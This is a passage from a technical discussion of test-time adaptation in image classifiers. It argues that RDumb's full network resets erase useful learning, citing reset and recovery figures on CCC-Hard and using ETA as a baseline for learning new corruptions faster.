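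RDumb's success is similarly limited as evidence. Its network cannot use anything it learned before the last reset, so when it beats a method that keeps everything, the older changes in that method must have done more harm than good, though some may still have been useful. Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and that recovery took an average of 214 batches. After harmful selective resets, the drop was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches. Full resets therefore erase useful learning, although much of it may concern only the corruption the network is facing at that moment.

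Recovering after a reset is also different from learning a new corruption faster. A network that had learned how to adapt should need fewer images for its tenth corruption than for its first. ETA's 12,500 images provide a baseline for this comparison, because ETA started from the original weights each time. RDumb cannot improve on that number because it keeps returning to the same starting point.
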